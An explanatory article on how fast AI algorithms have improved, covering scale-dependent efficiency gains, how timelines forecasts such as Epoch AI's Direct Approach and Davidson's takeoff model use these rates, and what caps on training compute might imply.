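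Vision transformers also need a lot of data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they overtook convolutional networks, the older standard design, only when pretrained on many more images than ImageNet's roughly one million. The equation can't represent this because it multiplies every training set in a given year by the same factor, so an advantage that only data-rich models had is spread across all of that year's models.

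The researchers defend their estimate on the grounds that they used each model at the scale its makers chose, where its design should work best. This is a good reason to trust the estimate for models near the largest budgets of their time, but a weaker reason to think that small models gained as much.

The best measurements of scale dependence come from language models. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small transformers while changing one component at a time, such as the optimizer, which adjusts the network during training. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold saving. The product of the separate savings was 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total stayed below 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had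 estimated 22,000-fold for the period.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, the LSTM's error fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) and the transformer's to compute^(−0.093). If the two exponents were equal, the transformer would save the same fraction of compute at every scale. Because they differ, its advantage grows in proportion to

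compute^(0.093 / 0.067 − 1) ≈ compute^0.39

so each tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large. Someone who followed the largest models over the years would see algorithms apparently improving, even if nobody had invented anything since the transformer.

Extending these trends to 2023 budgets gives a total saving of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Saving at 2023 budgets | Share of log gain |
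|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the savings multiply. The second row shows the switch to the balance Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, which saves more compute in larger models. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the log gain.

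The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is more than 10,000 times the compute used in most of them. In the post for Epoch AI, Ho called an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and one method of calculation gives a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. A better-tuned LSTM might also scale better. The version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference gave 6,930-fold, about twice the later figure, but the scale-dependent share is close to 90% in both versions.

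The 2.6-fold figure could even be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that it includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Two other studies found that the advantage of these models also grows with compute, reaching 7-fold in one study and 20-fold in the other.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improved at a fixed scale depend on which gains are counted. Using figures from an earlier version of the experiments, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about 13 months for models held at 10^18 operations. That estimate includes the transformer's large advantage at that scale. Tadepalli counts only the 2.6-fold gain that is independent of scale, which is 0.09 a year in natural log terms, or a doubling time of nearly eight years.

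Published results alone may not show whether algorithmic progress depends on scale. Ho and colleagues tried equations in which the scaling exponents could vary, and these predicted performance almost as well as their preferred version. When they checked for changes of pace, progress looked clearly faster after the start of 2017, but other dividing years showed little difference. Erdil and Besiroglu say that their vision data can't answer such questions.

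An older experiment offers some evidence for vision. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy and the compute needed to match ResNet-50's halved at almost the same rate. If savings grew strongly with scale, compute should have fallen faster for ResNet-50's accuracy, the harder target. This suggests that scale mattered little for the convolutional networks of 2012 to 2019, but the study came before vision transformers, for which scale dependence seems most likely.

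## How have AI timelines models used the nine-month estimate?

A 2023 forecast of transformative AI used the nine-month estimate as an input. Transformative AI means AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of this type calculate the effective compute of a training run by multiplying three quantities: the money a developer spends on the run, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the improvement in algorithms. The forecaster also guesses how much effective compute transformative AI would need, and predicts that it will arrive in the first year when a run can supply that much.

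Epoch AI's Direct Approach interactive model starts with an estimated cost of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and about 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, which gives 2.4 × 10^25 operations in total. If, for example, developers spend ten times as much by 2033 and a dollar buys ten times as many operations, a run will use 2.4 × 10^27 operations. If algorithms have also improved 10,000-fold, that run will do as well as one of 2.4 × 10^31 operations would have done with 2023 algorithms.

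### Inside the Direct Approach model

To guess how much compute transformative AI would need, Epoch AI starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. As a language model's error falls, a judge needs to read more of its text to tell it from a human expert's. The forecast treats AI as transformative once judges would need about as much text as a scientific paper contains, though the 80% interval for that length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Because another method might need less compute, the researchers treat the result as a soft upper bound and shrink its distance from 10^25 operations by two sevenths on a logarithmic scale. For example, a requirement of 10^32 operations becomes 10^30.

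Epoch AI takes its baseline rate of algorithmic progress, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, from the vision estimate. It multiplies this rate by a domain-transfer factor, which represents how fast algorithms for transformative AI might improve relative to those for vision. The factor comes from a staff poll and has a median of about 0.66. The distribution fitted to the poll gives about a one-in-five chance that algorithms for transformative AI improve faster than those for vision.

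This factor has a large effect because it changes the growth rate, and the difference compounds. Over ten years, growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year gives a 10,000-fold gain. Multiplying that rate by 0.66 cuts the gain to about 450-fold. The doubling time is then about 14 months, which is closer to Hernandez and Brown's 16 months than to the nine-month estimate.

The model also caps the total gain from algorithms. The median cap is about 5.2 orders of magnitude, or 160,000-fold, and growth slows smoothly as the gain approaches it. At the median rate, the cap has little effect before the late 2030s. With a cap near the low end of its 80% interval, about 180-fold, the gain after ten years would be about 160-fold instead of 450-fold.

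Until July 2023 the baseline came from a staff poll too, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75. The published description now gives the vision estimate of 0.4, but the mathematical specification below it still has a mean of 0.55 and a spread that reproduces the old poll almost exactly. Anyone who rebuilds the model from those equations would therefore get faster progress than the text describes. With the median transfer factor, 0.55 gives a gain of about 4,500-fold over ten years, ten times as much as 0.4 gives. The specification was probably not updated, since its figures for spending growth also match a range that Epoch AI replaced in October 2023.

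With its 2023 inputs, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median year of 2029. Epoch AI presented these figures to illustrate what extrapolation predicts, not as the authors' overall view. The transfer factor matters less for dates as near as 2029. Seven years of progress at the median rates gives a gain of about 70-fold with the factor and 630-fold without it. That difference is probably small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute is needed. Because error falls so slowly with compute, a modest change in the required length of text greatly changes the required compute.

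The forecast uses only one of the two rates in the vision study, leaving out the growth of effective data. It also has no component for the supply of training data, so neither a data shortage nor algorithms that need less data can affect when it predicts transformative AI will arrive. The model applies the same algorithmic multiplier to every training run in a given year, whatever its size, and assumes that algorithms will improve at the projected rate even if spending stalls.

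### From ImageNet to general AI

Erdil and Besiroglu had warned readers against forecasting timelines from a point estimate of about one doubling a year. They expected slower progress towards general AI than on ImageNet, partly because some ImageNet gains don't carry over to other tasks. They also pointed out that researchers can see at once whether an idea improves an ImageNet score, but can't test ideas that directly on a general AI that doesn't exist yet.

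Ajeya Cotra had made the same point about feedback in a 2020 forecast based on comparisons with biological brains, and roughly halved Hernandez and Brown's rate of progress to allow for it. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that some adjustment was justified, but that halving the rate was not very principled. The halving may also have been too pessimistic. Anson Ho's 2026 post for Epoch AI notes an argument that Cotra's original median forecast of about 2050 was more than a decade too late because it underestimated algorithmic progress.

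The Direct Approach model partly follows the warning by using wide distributions instead of point estimates. But the size of the adjustment is still a matter of opinion, because a staff poll determines how far to discount the vision estimate, which itself replaced a different staff poll.

### Forecasts based on research effort

Other forecasts make algorithmic progress depend on how much research people do. They use the returns to research, usually written r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. With AI systems doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1.

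Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) is a well-known forecast of this kind, and Epoch staff programmed its model, but its calibration doesn't use the nine-month estimate. Davidson used Hernandez and Brown's sixteen-month estimate, which is equivalent to growth of 52% a year in log terms. He divided that rate by 20% growth in computer vision research to get an r of about 2.5, then halved it to 1.25 for much the same reason as Cotra. A separate summary of the work cites a newer Epoch estimate of ten months for ImageNet, apparently the nine-month estimate rounded, as a sign that algorithms were improving very fast.

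Using nine months in the same calculation would have raised r to about 4.6, or 2.3 after halving. Davidson found that an r of 2.5 would bring forward the arrival of AI that can do all cognitive tasks by about three years, so the newer estimate would have brought it forward by nearly as much. The simulations drew r from a range of 0.8 to 5, which includes 2.3.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use the vision study as one of the sources for their estimates of r. They survey ways to measure r, the simplest of which is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research. In the US economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. For computer vision, they had only an average rate of algorithmic progress and a count of people publishing relevant papers. They therefore started from broad assumptions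 about r and updated them on effectively a single data point.

Their median estimate of r for vision was above 1, but the evidence could not rule out a value below 1. Epoch AI's summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, cites both the vision study and Hernandez and Brown for the average rates of progress, without specifying which rate went into the estimate. With the simple method, using nine months would give an r about 1.8 times as high as using sixteen months. The researchers put more weight on computer chess, where detailed records gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. They also warn that the threshold of 1 doesn't strictly apply to the vision estimate, because the threshold concerns the compute needed to run AI researchers, whereas the vision data measure the compute needed to train a model.

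### Newer estimates of the overall rate

Forecasters no longer need to borrow a rate from vision, because they have estimates from language models:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Vision (2022) | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Vision with the median transfer factor | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| Pretraining of language models (2024) | about 3-fold | about 8 months |
| All training of language models (Ho's 2026 guess) | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

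The 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues gave nearly the same overall rate as the one for vision. It suggested that the transfer factor had been too pessimistic for language models, though not necessarily for transformative AI.

Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was much faster, at about tenfold a year with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It covers pretraining, post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason), and gains from better training data. The vision rate of 2.5-fold a year is narrower, so the difference between the two doesn't show that algorithms alone began to improve four times as fast.

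Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gave several reasons to doubt such high rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold growth a year would mean a nearly million-fold gain, but their designs don't look that different. Some of the apparent gain may come from distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took only 3% as much compute to train, but the 3% leaves out the compute spent on the larger model. A direct comparison of GPT-3 with a later OpenAI model that used about the same compute suggests gains of only 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

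Some newer methods also bring back the problem of choosing a target. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would grow 5^12-fold, or about 240 million-fold. Ho discounts such cases and looks at the median over many targets.

A forecast's conclusion can depend on the rate of algorithmic progress it assumes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year, so r, the ratio of the two growth rates, is 1. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, raised research productivity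 by 15%. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, based on a survey answer they consider too high.

If algorithmic efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the rough estimate of 9%. This doesn't show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because the 9% is doubtful and research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower r again. But Cunningham and colleagues' negative answer depends heavily on using the 2024 rate.

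### What if compute stops growing?

In the comments on Erdil and Besiroglu's post about the vision study, readers debated what the result implied for a pause in AI development. One pointed out that most proposals would stop only very large training runs. This reader argued that algorithmic progress would continue, because researchers find better algorithms mainly through many small experiments, and that such a pause would therefore at most roughly double the time until advanced AI.

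A rough calculation gives a somewhat longer delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold, algorithms supply 38% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms alone would then take about 2.6 times as long to reach a given level of effective compute. At Ho's tenfold rate, they would take about 1.7 times as long.

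Both figures assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, which another reader disputed. The vision study divides up past progress but doesn't show what would have happened with less compute. The reader argued that researchers need compute to find out which of their many ideas work, so algorithmic progress would stagnate if compute did. The first reader replied that a pause on large runs would not stop compute from getting cheaper or small experiments from continuing. A third participant thought that large experiments probably mattered too, since researchers have to check that a method still works at scale.

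Later evidence supports both sides. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. A ban on the largest runs could leave much of this experimental work unaffected, but the estimate also shows how much compute the search for better algorithms uses. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A lab that could run only small experiments might not be able to tell which innovations would work at large scale.

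Scale dependence adds a separate reason to expect a slowdown. Even if researchers found new algorithms just as quickly, those algorithms might bring little benefit without bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for an AI system's capability, C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

The first formula is the usual assumption, and the second is a deliberately extreme case of scale dependence. Suppose A and T are both 100. Both formulas then give 10,000. If algorithms become ten times better while compute stays fixed, the first formula gives 100,000, but the second still gives 10,000. If compute then also grows tenfold, both give a million. A forecaster who saw only the beginning and the end couldn't tell the formulas apart, but their predictions differ greatly if compute stops growing.

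A milder version of this effect could make a cap on training runs last longer. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement to limit runs to 10^24 operations. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is part of their case for restricting algorithms research too. If a dangerous capability now needs 10^27 operations, algorithms would have to improve 1,000-fold to bring it under the cap. This would take about six years if efficiency doubles every 7 months, the pace Forethought derives for language models while compute was growing. It would take about eleven years at the 13-month pace for fixed compute, and a cap could last much longer without another advance as large as the transformer.

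The reverse policy, letting compute grow while trying to hold back algorithmic progress, looks harder if gains depend on scale. Forethought argues that a method whose advantage grows with compute becomes easier to notice as training runs get bigger. By 2026 even a badly built transformer would clearly beat the older LSTM design, so researchers would have been unlikely to miss it for long.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why a halt in compute growth might slow algorithmic progress less than past data suggest. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger compute budgets. Under a lasting limit, they would have more reason to look for methods that make the most of small training runs, as some academic labs already do. The estimates all come from a period of rapid compute growth, so they can't show how well researchers would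 succeed.
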